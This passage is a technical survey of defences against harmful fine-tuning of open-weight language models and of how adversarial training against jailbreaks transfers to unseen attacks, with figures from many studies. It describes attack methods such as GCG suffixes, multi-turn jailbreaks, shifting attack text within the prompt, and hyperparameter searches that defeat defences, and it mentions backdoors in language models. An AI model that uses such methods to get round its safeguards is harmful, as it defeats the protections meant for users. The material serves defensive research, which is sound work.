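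Most of the protection comes from the noise term. After an attack with 10,000 harmful examples, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmfulness score of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the strength of the updates, as rated by a classifier on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.12 to 0.13 when trained with the full loss, but 0.70 to 0.77 when the researchers left out the noise term. Vaccine scored 0.72 to 0.76, so it gave no protection against this attack.

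Without its noise term, RepNoise changes mainly the last layers of the network. Rosati and colleagues tested whether depth matters by freezing some layers while applying RepNoise. Freezing the ten or so earliest layers removed the protection completely, while freezing the later layers made little difference.

RepNoise lowered the model's score by about one point on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and two points on a set of school science questions. The defended model also learned the video-game task on which the earlier demonstration of immunisation had failed, matching the original model's score. However, harmless training may weaken the defence. After the defended model was fine-tuned on one of five harmless datasets, an attack that had previously raised its harmfulness score to 0.08 raised it to 0.27.

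The defence generalised well only within one dataset. When the researchers withheld a category of harm, such as violence, during hardening and then attacked with it, the score stayed at 0.14 or below, but the withheld categories came from the same dataset as the training data. A different set of harmful questions broke the defence, and a model hardened against harmful answers had no protection against training on toxic text. Rosati and colleagues also say that an attacker can defeat the defence by searching thoroughly for good training settings. The failure on new questions seems the more serious problem, because defenders can rarely guess which dataset an attacker will use.

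### Penalising the gain from one harmful step

RepNoise tries to make harmful answers hard to represent. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, instead try to make the first step of harmful training unrewarding. Let $f$ be the model's loss on refusals and $h$ its loss on harmful answers. Booster minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda \left[ h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}\right) \right]$$

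The expression in square brackets is how much one harmful step of length $\alpha$ would lower the harmful loss. For small steps this gain is about $\alpha \lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert$, so Booster looks for weights where the harmful gradient is small. Vaccine flattens the refusal loss against shifts in the activations, and Booster flattens the harmful loss against changes in the weights. (Nguyen and colleagues use the same kind of flattening to prepare a model for Antibody's example weights.)

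Each Booster step computes three gradients: one on refusals, one on harmful answers before the simulated step, and one on harmful answers after it. An exact calculation would also need second derivatives, which require too much computation for large models, so the method omits them.

A model's loss on harmful answers can fall slowly during fine-tuning even if it starts relatively low. The Booster model's loss started lower than an ordinary safety-trained model's and fell slowly, while the ordinary model's fell steeply and ended up well below the Booster model's.

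The Booster team compared the methods on Llama-2-7B, again with film reviews of which 10% were harmful. The figures are from 2024 and favour the team's own method:

| Preparation | Hours of safety training | Memory (GB) | Harmful answers, 1,000 examples | Harmful answers, 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.54 | 49.3 | 33.7% | 75.3% |
| Vaccine | 1.06 | 50.5 | 28.3% | 73.8% |
| RepNoise | 2.69 | 72.5 | 32.1% | 73.1% |
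| Booster | 1.86 | 57.9 | 8.3% | 50.9% |

Booster did not reduce accuracy on the film reviews, which was 93.2% with 1,000 examples, compared with 93.1% after ordinary preparation. Its protection weakens as the customer's file grows, even though the harmful share stays at 10%. We would expect this from a defence that makes each harmful step smaller, since a larger file provides more steps. On open-ended instructions, Booster lowered harmful answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

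The method needs few harmful examples to prepare the model. With 50 examples, 5.1% of answers were harmful after the attack, but with 20, 54.0% were. The method is much more sensitive to its settings. Increasing the length of the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the share of harmful answers from 8.3% to 72.4%, so a developer would have to tune it carefully.

### Simulating a whole attack

A real attacker takes hundreds of steps, and flattening the first one may not affect the rest. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore simulate a longer attack. Their method, TAR, is adversarial training in which the attacks change the weights instead of the prompt:

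$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}} \big[ L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how dangerous the model is after a simulated attack on its weights $\theta$. The second preserves its other abilities, partly by keeping its activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

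At each training step, the method copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for $K$ steps. It then computes the gradient that would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original weights. This approximation treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because tracking every weight's effect through all $K$ steps would take far too much computation.

The inner loop adds $K$ gradient computations to each outer step. Tamirisa and colleagues used $K = 64$. They wanted protection against short attacks as well as long ones, and simulating every length from 1 to 64 separately would take $64 \times 65 / 2 = 2{,}080$ attack steps. They instead ran one attack of 64 steps and measured the danger at points along the way. If they measured it at every fourth step, as they suggest, the total is

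$$64 + 16 + 1 = 81$$

gradient computations per outer step, where the last one is for ordinary text. Ordinary training needs one. Over the 750 outer steps in their main experiments that comes to 60,750 gradients, of which 48,000 belong to simulated attacks. They ran the method on eight data-centre graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, and name the cost of larger models as a limitation.

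The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When the researchers trained the model to give the attacker a high cross-entropy loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but soon fell again. This is a reason to doubt defences that simulate only one step. The researchers had more success training the attacked model towards maximum entropy, where it spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. With that target, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

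The main test measured dangerous knowledge, using multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. The researchers attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 26 ways, typically for 500 steps:

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | Dangerous knowledge, TAR after attack | Other knowledge, no defence | Other knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
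| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

For biosecurity, the best of the four alternatives scored 61.3% on dangerous knowledge after the attacks, so TAR was much more resistant than any of them. But TAR also lowered accuracy on other knowledge by 10.6 points on average, and the biosecurity model lost about 30% of its margin over random guessing. A weaker setting kept that model's accuracy on other knowledge at 62.5% instead of 54.7%, but its accuracy on dangerous knowledge after the attacks rose to 39.9%.

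TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, which is apparently harder than making a model unable to answer biology questions. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR (the paper's text gives 61.7%) and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The protection also depends on which attacks the developer simulated. An early version failed against one two-stage attack, which left dangerous knowledge at 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to the inner loop lowered this to 29.7%. That is encouraging for known attacks, but the developer can't update a model that people have already downloaded. The finished version was still less reliable against some step sizes and methods that train only a few added weights.

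Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their first results because a software fault had made the order of the data in the tests overlap with the order in training. After they fixed it, the protection held for 500 steps across different data orders, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the order.

Honest users could still train the defended model on economics, which raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and restored little dangerous knowledge. They would need to keep hazardous biology out of their training data, though. When the defence withstood an attack, the attacked model also scored poorly on ordinary subjects.

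### Making harmful training damage the model

Tamirisa and colleagues treat the loss of ordinary ability after an attack as a side effect. Other researchers aim for this loss, reasoning that a model that can no longer write coherently can't give useful answers to dangerous requests.

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, sets harmful and ordinary training against each other. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. A harmful step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on ordinary answers by about

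$$-\eta \, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta \, \lVert g_a \rVert \lVert g_b \rVert \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

When the cosine is negative, each step of harmful training makes ordinary text less likely, so SEAM includes the cosine in the loss it minimises. The loss has two further terms. One lowers the probability of harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse.

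Minimising a cosine between gradients normally requires second derivatives. SEAM estimates them by moving the weights slightly and comparing the gradients before and after, which takes four gradient computations per step for this term alone.

Wang and colleagues tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Hardening Llama-2-7B lowered its average score on general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%, and its accuracy after fine-tuning on school mathematics from 18.8% to 17.3%. These losses are far smaller than TAR's, although the two teams used different models and tests. The hardened model also wrongly refused fewer harmless questions than the original.

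In one experiment they built the defence from seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The table gives the harmfulness score followed by the general test score, both in percent:

| Attack | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| Medium | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| Strongest | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

The strongest attack left the defended model performing near the level of guessing. The weakest attack produced the most awkward result for the defence because it narrowly succeeded. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% while its general score is above 30%. No attack met that standard in their main experiment, where the harmful data came from categories the defence had seen.

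When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term from SEAM, attacks no longer damaged the model's general ability, so the term does cause the collapse. However, an attacker who ruins a copy loses little, because they can start again from the original download with different settings. The obvious next attempt is to also train on ordinary text to preserve the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood a version of this attack, but they leave attacks designed specifically to avoid the collapse for later work. They also did not test very large models.

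In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) aim for the same collapse with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes their method simpler than the others. They train the model to respond to dangerous requests with good answers to different questions, such as instructions for making coffee. An attacker who then trains the model on harmful answers also makes those good answers less likely. Because the model uses the same weights to answer harmless questions well, its general ability should fall too.

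The paper proves, for a simplified model that picks features and classifies them, that general ability can decline under certain conditions. It doesn't prove that a real language model meets those conditions. Chen and colleagues report that in experiments harmful training did reduce general ability, while harmless training preserved it. A small drawback is that someone who asks a dangerous question gets an irrelevant answer instead of a refusal that explains the problem.

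### Keeping one part of the model out of reach

With all these defences, the attacker can still change every weight. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a release in which users can train most of the weights but the provider keeps control of a small safety component.

The component contains a cubic layer, which blocks or weakens the gradient from harmful examples. The function $u^3$ has slope $3u^2$, so at $u = 0.01$ the slope is 0.0003 and almost none of the gradient passes back through the layer. At $u = 1$ the slope is 3. The layer can therefore block learning from some inputs and allow it from others, depending on the size of their activations. A second part, the inverse adapter, restores the model's normal output, so the layer affects training without changing the model's answers.

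Before release, the developer uses a set of harmful examples to fix the threshold for which activations to protect. The layer also needs to block harmful examples outside that set, and Huang and colleagues report that protection extends to nearby examples from the same distribution. In six combinations of model and dataset, attack success after fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release.

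The claim is limited to harmful data that resembles the developer's own, so it does not go beyond what RepNoise achieved within one dataset. The threshold also has to let safe examples through. It did this well on the easier datasets, but on BeaverTails, the collection of harmful questions and answers that most of these teams use, blocking more harmful examples interfered more clearly with useful training. The method also depends on the cubic layer staying in place. An attacker who could replace it would presumably get the gradient back, so the method doesn't suit a release in which users control all the weights.

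### Whether a developer can keep training slow

Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and TAR all aim to make harmful training slower or less productive. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits on defences that control the convergence rate, the speed at which training approaches its lowest loss. It recommends cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture as more promising.

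A textbook example, much simpler than a language model, shows why the speed of harmful training is hard to control. Suppose harmful training has to move one weight to the value that minimizes the attacker's loss, and the loss has curvature $c$ around that value. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta c$. If $\eta c = 0.1$, the attacker covers 99% of the distance in 44 steps. If the developer makes the loss a hundred times flatter, the attacker needs about 4,600 steps, but can get back to 44 by making $\eta$ a hundred times larger.

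The developer can respond by making the loss very steep in a second direction, so that large steps overshoot and training breaks down. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest is called the condition number. At a ratio of 1,000, an attacker who takes the largest step that doesn't overshoot in the steep direction is back to needing about 4,600 steps. But an attacker who knows the two directions can remove the obstacle by using a different step size for each. Rescaling the weights this way changes how fast the model learns without changing what it can learn.

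In a real model, the attacker would have to find the right directions among billions of weights, which could take a lot of compute. The example therefore counts against strong resistance but doesn't rule out weak resistance.

The experiments fit this fairly well. A thorough search for training settings defeats RepNoise, and TAR is less reliable against step sizes it did not simulate. SEAM is a partial exception, because larger steps also do more damage to the model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* tries to improve on condition numbers by moving the model to a plateau, a wide region where the harmful loss is nearly flat. Its mathematical guarantees assume that every update uses the whole dataset, but real training uses small random batches.

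### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

An attacker can quickly recover an ability that a defence has hidden, but has to teach the model from the beginning if it never had the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing hazardous biology from the pre-training data. A search that took little compute flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a trained classifier checked them. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what was left.

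The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is 20 times as many steps as in the typical TAR test, though this is a rough comparison because the models and data differed. The researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, whereas TAR's biosecurity model lost more than 12 points. Part of the reason may be that filtering does not have to separate dangerous knowledge from everything the network has learned that depends on it.

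With filtering, the developer has to choose what to remove before pre-training begins, and correcting a mistake could mean training a new model. Hardening is much cheaper for a company that has already trained one. Filtering also removes any legitimate biology that the classifier mistakes for dangerous material, which would matter more to a medical researcher than to most users.

Filtering also protects only when a harmful task requires knowledge that the user can't supply. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Many harmful completions also require no rare knowledge. A model needs only ordinary language skills to write hate speech and ordinary programming skills to write insecure code, so a developer could not remove those skills without ruining the model.

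## Testing transfer to new attacks, and the results for attacks through the prompt

Several hardening methods worked well against the harmful data their developers had planned for but much less well against other data. Attacks through the prompt raise the same problem, because users can invent a new kind of attack after a developer trains a model to refuse an existing one. To test whether protection transfers, researchers design and train a defence without using at least one attack, then test the defence against it. How much they learn depends on how different that attack is from the ones used in training.

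### Four degrees of novelty

The smallest change is to use new examples. The developer trains the model on one set of attacked requests and tests it on others that the same attack produced. With new settings, the attacker uses the same method but, for example, runs it for longer or puts the added text in a different part of the prompt.

An attack from a new family uses a different method, such as role-play instead of a string of meaningless characters. A new threat model changes what the attacker can alter. For example, a model trained to resist prompt attacks faces a new threat model when someone fine-tunes it on harmful answers. Suites such as TamperBench test this kind of attack.

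Papers use "unseen attack" for all of these. A defence that blocks 99% of new examples may only recognise the quirks of the program that generated them, so blocking 99% of attacks from a new family is much stronger evidence of transfer. The boundaries are also a matter of judgement, since some researchers count moving the added text within the prompt as a new threat model, even though the attacker still controls only the prompt.

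### Measuring what carries over

Suppose researchers train one copy of a model on attack A and another on attack B. They then run both attacks on each copy and on the original model. These invented attack success rates have a row for each kind of training and a column for each test:

| Training | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| On A | 10% | 50% |
| On B | 70% | 20% |

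Training on A lowers B's success rate by 30 points, from 80% to 50%. Training on B itself lowers it by 60 points, so half of the available protection carried over. In general, if $s_0(B)$ is B's success rate against the original model and $s_A(B)$ is its success rate after training on A, the share carried over is

$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{s_0(B) - s_A(B)}{s_0(B) - s_B(B)}$$

In the other direction, the share is $20/80$, or a quarter, so transfer from A to B can differ from transfer from B to A. The share is negative if training on A makes B more successful. It is above 1 if training on A protects against B better than training on B does, which can happen when A is the stronger attack. When direct training barely helps, the denominator is close to zero and the share means very little.

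Many papers never train a model on the held-out attack, so the denominator is unknown. It is at most $s_0(B)$, because the success rate can't fall below zero. If the defence helped at all, dividing the fall by $s_0(B)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the share, which in the example is $30/80$, or 0.375.

Small tests make the share imprecise. When each success rate is based on 100 separate requests, the rates in column B have standard errors of four or five points, and the share of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.1. The true share could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. A model's answers also vary between attempts. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten answers to each attacked prompt and had a judge score them from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1.

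In the example, a model that refused every request would get a share of $80/60$, or 1.33. Evidence of transfer therefore needs to include the over-refusal rate (the fraction of harmless requests that the model refuses) as well as the attack success rates.

Researchers with several families of attack can test transfer by leaving each one out of training in turn. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this for a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.9% to 100% of the attacks from each of the four families when that family was left out, without flagging any harmless prompts. It screens prompts and does not change the language model, so this is an example of how to run the test, but it doesn't show whether trained refusals would transfer as well.

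### Lessons from image classifiers

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used an earlier, similar measure. They attacked classifiers with distortions such as simulated fog and snow. For each attack, they added up a classifier's accuracy over six strengths, divided by the same sum for the best accuracy that training on that attack could achieve, and multiplied by 100. Unlike the share above, their score does not subtract the performance of an undefended model.

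The researchers trained some classifiers against a standard attack that changes every pixel by a small amount, and then tested them on six other attacks:

| Strength of attack in training | Accuracy on normal images | Score on the training attack | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

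If we subtract the undefended score, roughly a third of the available protection carried over at strength 4, but only a fifth at strength 32. Stronger training improved the classifier against the attack used in training, up to a point, but made it worse against the others. A developer who tested only against the training attack would have chosen too strong a setting.

The strength of the test attack also matters. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang et al., 2019) shows a classifier that seemed to resist a new distortion when it was mild but failed when it was strong, and recommends testing a range of strengths. It also found that training on one kind of distortion sometimes reduced robustness to others. *Position* (2024), a paper on adversarial examples, reported that researchers still had little understanding of which other attacks a given defence would resist.

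### Transfer between attacks on language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of transfer for language models. The tests used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. For most experiments, the researchers turned the models into classifiers that choose between two labels, because a successful attack on a classifier is easy to define. An attack succeeds if it makes the model misclassify an example it had classified correctly before.

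Four of the six classification tasks involved ordinary text: detecting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. The other two were simple comparisons of two passwords and of the lengths of two words. A seventh task measured how often attacks made Qwen2.5 chat models answer harmful requests from StrongREJECT.

All three attacks in the study add meaningless text to the prompt. The weakest picks the text at random. GCG, the strongest, uses the model's gradients to search for text that causes a mistake. BEAST searches faster and doesn't use gradients.

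Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one about 50 times smaller.

The researchers then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, then trained it on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The classifiers mostly kept or improved their accuracy on ordinary text.

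Protection against other attacks was less even:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | GCG with a longer search | Protection at every size |
| GCG | BEAST | Strong protection at every size |
| Random text | GCG | Some protection for small models, less for large ones |
| GCG at the end of the prompt | GCG slightly before the end | Most of the protection for large models, less for small ones |
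| GCG at the end of the prompt | GCG at the start | No reliable protection at any size |

Training on GCG protected against BEAST roughly in proportion to how well it protected against GCG, and this protection was still improving when the experiments ended. However, BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG, and both add meaningless text to the end of the prompt. A model that had only learned to ignore such endings would therefore resist both, even though BEAST is a new method.

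Training on the weak attack, random text, worked much less well. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%. If training on GCG itself would have lowered the rate to 5%, the 20-point fall is about 0.22 of the reduction that training would have achieved. Larger models gained less, possibly because they already ignored random text and needed more sophisticated examples. A developer choosing a single attack to train on should therefore prefer the strongest one available.

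The failure at the start of the prompt is the most worrying result in the table, because the attacker used the same search and the same kind of text, and changed only its position. It suggests that the models had learned something quite narrow about the end of the prompt. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once, because it took a lot of compute. They also found that transfer to a slightly earlier position depended on the task, since the smallest Qwen2.5 model's resistance transferred on spam but not on the harder task of choosing the more harmless conversation.

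All these transfer results come from classifiers, so they apply most directly to the filters that companies put around chatbots. The researchers call for more work on models that write answers. The attacks also all use meaningless text, so the experiments do not show whether training on GCG helps against role-play or persuasion.

### Attack compute and training compute

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute that a defender spends on adversarial training with the compute that an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate. For each model size, the relationship is close to a power law:

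$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,b}$$

In every case studied, $b$ was below 1. If it were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their spending. The defender did even worse against forms of attack that were missing from training.

This describes how the compute requirements grow, not how large they are. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a model's pre-training compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training and under 10% of the time afterwards. That training used 0.001% of pre-training compute, the same as ten attacks, and the defender does it only once, while the attacker needs compute for every email.

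Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute, because each training step uses more. The compute needed to attack them also grew relative to the compute needed to defend them. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates far beyond the classifiers they tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters.

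### Training on disturbed activations

A developer can't train on an attack that nobody has invented. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by attacking the model's activations instead of its prompts. Many different prompts might lead to the same bad internal state, so training the model to behave well in that state could protect against all of them.

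Split the network into an early part $f$, which turns the input $x$ into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns those activations into an output. Latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is nearly the same formula as Vaccine's, but the disturbance $\delta_i$ affects one layer instead of all of them, and the correct output $y_i$ need not be a refusal. Open Philanthropy pointed out that some disturbances may produce activations that no real prompt could cause. Part of the training may therefore be wasted.

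The researchers tested LAT on image classifiers using 18 held-out attacks. They plotted robustness against accuracy on normal images for many training runs, and measured how far each method improved the best available combinations of the two. By this measure, LAT improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68%. Most ordinary adversarial training runs made the classifier more vulnerable to the held-out attacks.

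A text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries improved by only 1.1% on misleading examples that people had written. The researchers also tried several layers and chose one that gave good accuracy and robustness. If they judged robustness on the held-out attacks, those attacks influenced the design, which made the test easier than it looks.

They report that LAT usually helped in text generation as well. But in some configurations, both LAT and ordinary adversarial training strengthened a backdoor in a language model when the training examples did not contain the backdoor's trigger.

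### Aiming at a particular harmful answer

The original version of LAT looks for any disturbance that makes the right answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, look for one that makes a chosen harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ more likely:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

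They apply the disturbance to four layers, only at the tokens of the prompt, and then train the model to refuse despite it. This is called targeted LAT. For prompt attacks, they combined it with refusal training and with similar disturbances to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input. The training included harmful requests but no attacks written as text, so every attack below except the direct request was held out. The figures are attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

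| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Combined method with targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewording by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplied opening of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The combined method did at least as well as refusal training on every attack. Success for the supplied-opening attack fell by 42.0 points from 48.8%, so the share carried over is at least 0.86. The minimum for refusal training alone is 0.72, so the disturbances account for only part of the transfer. The methods differed most clearly on rewording, where refusal training increased attack success and the combined method reduced it.

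With the combined method, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The attack success rates may be too high, because when the researchers checked the automated judge by hand, they estimated that for some attacks most of the answers it had labeled harmful were not.

The method took nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, compared with more than 6,500 times as many for R2D2, an earlier defence that runs GCG during training. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

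Sheshadri and colleagues also report that adding targeted LAT to preference training removed backdoors without the developer knowing the trigger. This result is more encouraging than the earlier backdoor results, although the two papers used different training methods.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. This defence also works on activations, but it trains the model to redirect them when they start to represent something harmful, so that the model can't continue the harmful answer. The prompt that produced the activations should therefore matter less. In the original tests, unseen single-message attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average.

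Attacks spread over several messages were far more successful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used another language model to lead each conversation gradually towards one of ten harmful goals. Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers refused all ten when asked directly, but 54.2% of the automated conversations succeeded. This was only slightly below the rate for the original model, so almost none of the protection carried over.

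Circuit breakers did hold up against a new source of meaningless suffixes. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) tested a model trained to generate many such suffixes quickly. The model's suffixes got past circuit breakers on Llama-2-7B-Chat for only 10 of 520 harmful requests, or 1.9%. The researchers suspect that those ten suffixes produced activations unlike any in the circuit breakers' training data. That explanation would also fit the results for long conversations, though the two studies used different models and scored attacks differently.

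A developer who read only the 3.8% figure would probably have expected much better protection in multi-turn conversations than the model showed. The held-out attacks used to measure it came from several families, but each had to succeed in a single message.

### Ordinary language as a gap in training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that models trained against optimised attacks can still fail when someone rewords or translates a harmful request. They distinguish two reasons why adversarial training leaves a model vulnerable. It may not find the worst disturbance near a training prompt, or its training prompts may not cover the ways people actually write. Methods such as LAT address the first problem, but searching harder around the same prompts does little for the second.

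Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, starts with a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that might plausibly come before it. The researchers generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were defending. They then trained the model on these prompts while perturbing the prompts' embeddings.

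A simple bound shows when this should help. Suppose the loss under attack never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means completely different ones. Then the average loss on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the average loss on real prompts. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the difference is at most 0.5. The guarantee weakens as the diffusion model's imitation of human writing gets worse, and $\varepsilon$ is hard to measure.

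Hu and colleagues report that their defence is considerably more robust than earlier methods, including LAT and circuit breakers, in tests on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. One of the test attacks uses prompts from a diffusion model, as the defence's own training does. That attack therefore mostly tests the new defence on new examples of a kind of attack it has trained on, while it is a new family for LAT and circuit breakers. The comparison is fairer on the other attacks, such as GCG and rewording by another model.

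### Newer defences and the choice of training attacks

If a model recognises a harmful request through its disguise, training on the disguise may be unnecessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives some evidence for this. The method learns which of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, to strengthen or weaken. Its developers trained versions on different kinds of harmful prompt:

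| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Attacks written by people only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 10.08% |

The version trained only on plain requests rejected almost as many attacks as the version trained on everything. These rates are averages over the attacks in the test, so they could hide a weak result on one family of attacks. All four versions also wrongly refused about a tenth of the requests in the over-refusal test, which is a substantial drawback for a chatbot.

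The choice of training attack mattered more in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), where the defence teaches a model to reason about the basic operations attackers use to build disguised requests. Attack success was below 5% for the three attacks whose operations were in training and below 10% for four others. Some sources of training operations gave good protection against new attacks, while others gave much less. The researchers suggest that transfer is best between attacks with related strategies.

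*DARWIN* (2026) tests whether a wider variety of training attacks helps. It trains a guard, a separate model that screens prompts, while a second model keeps inventing new attack strategies. Attacks from families excluded from training succeeded 54% of the time when the attacker had a pool of 50 strategies, and 26% of the time when it had 200. Against a guard trained only on the original 50, they succeeded 49% of the time by the end, so the new strategies account for most of the improvement.

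Attackers who adapt to a particular defence can succeed more often than any fixed test suggests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that training may never make a model completely robust to prompt attacks.

### Methods found by automated researchers

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who designed a defence and then chose the attacks to test it on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner separated these two jobs in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including compliance with prompt attacks.

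For prompt attacks, five agents worked in parallel on Phi-4-mini, a small open model, for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not use answers from a stronger model as training data.

A separate program scored each method on three kinds of attack: a meaningless suffix, a role-play persona and a rewording of the request. For each one it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

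$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model resists 40% of attacks and the trained model resists 85%, the method has closed 0.75 of the gap to full resistance. This equals the drop in the attack success rate divided by the original rate, so on a held-out attack it gives the minimum share of the resistance that transferred.

The program combined the three results using a geometric mean, which heavily penalises a weakness against any one attack. A method that closed 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gaps would score 0.43, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.63. A method that made no progress on even one attack would score zero.

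The agents' defenses against prompt attacks combined further safety training with direct edits to the part of the model's activations associated with refusing. The agents switched from training on example answers to training on preferences when that worked better. The researchers then tested the leading method on StrongREJECT, which the agents had not seen during the search. StrongREJECT used a type of attack absent from the other tests and a different way of grading answers.

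The leading method beat the untrained model on this held-out test, as the leading methods did for the other nine kinds of behaviour. A method chosen from the leaders also worked on a larger model, but the researchers had used the held-out scores to choose it, so that result is not fully independent. They therefore ran conversations of up to five turns in which another AI model generated new scenarios, and the chosen methods improved behaviour in almost every case.

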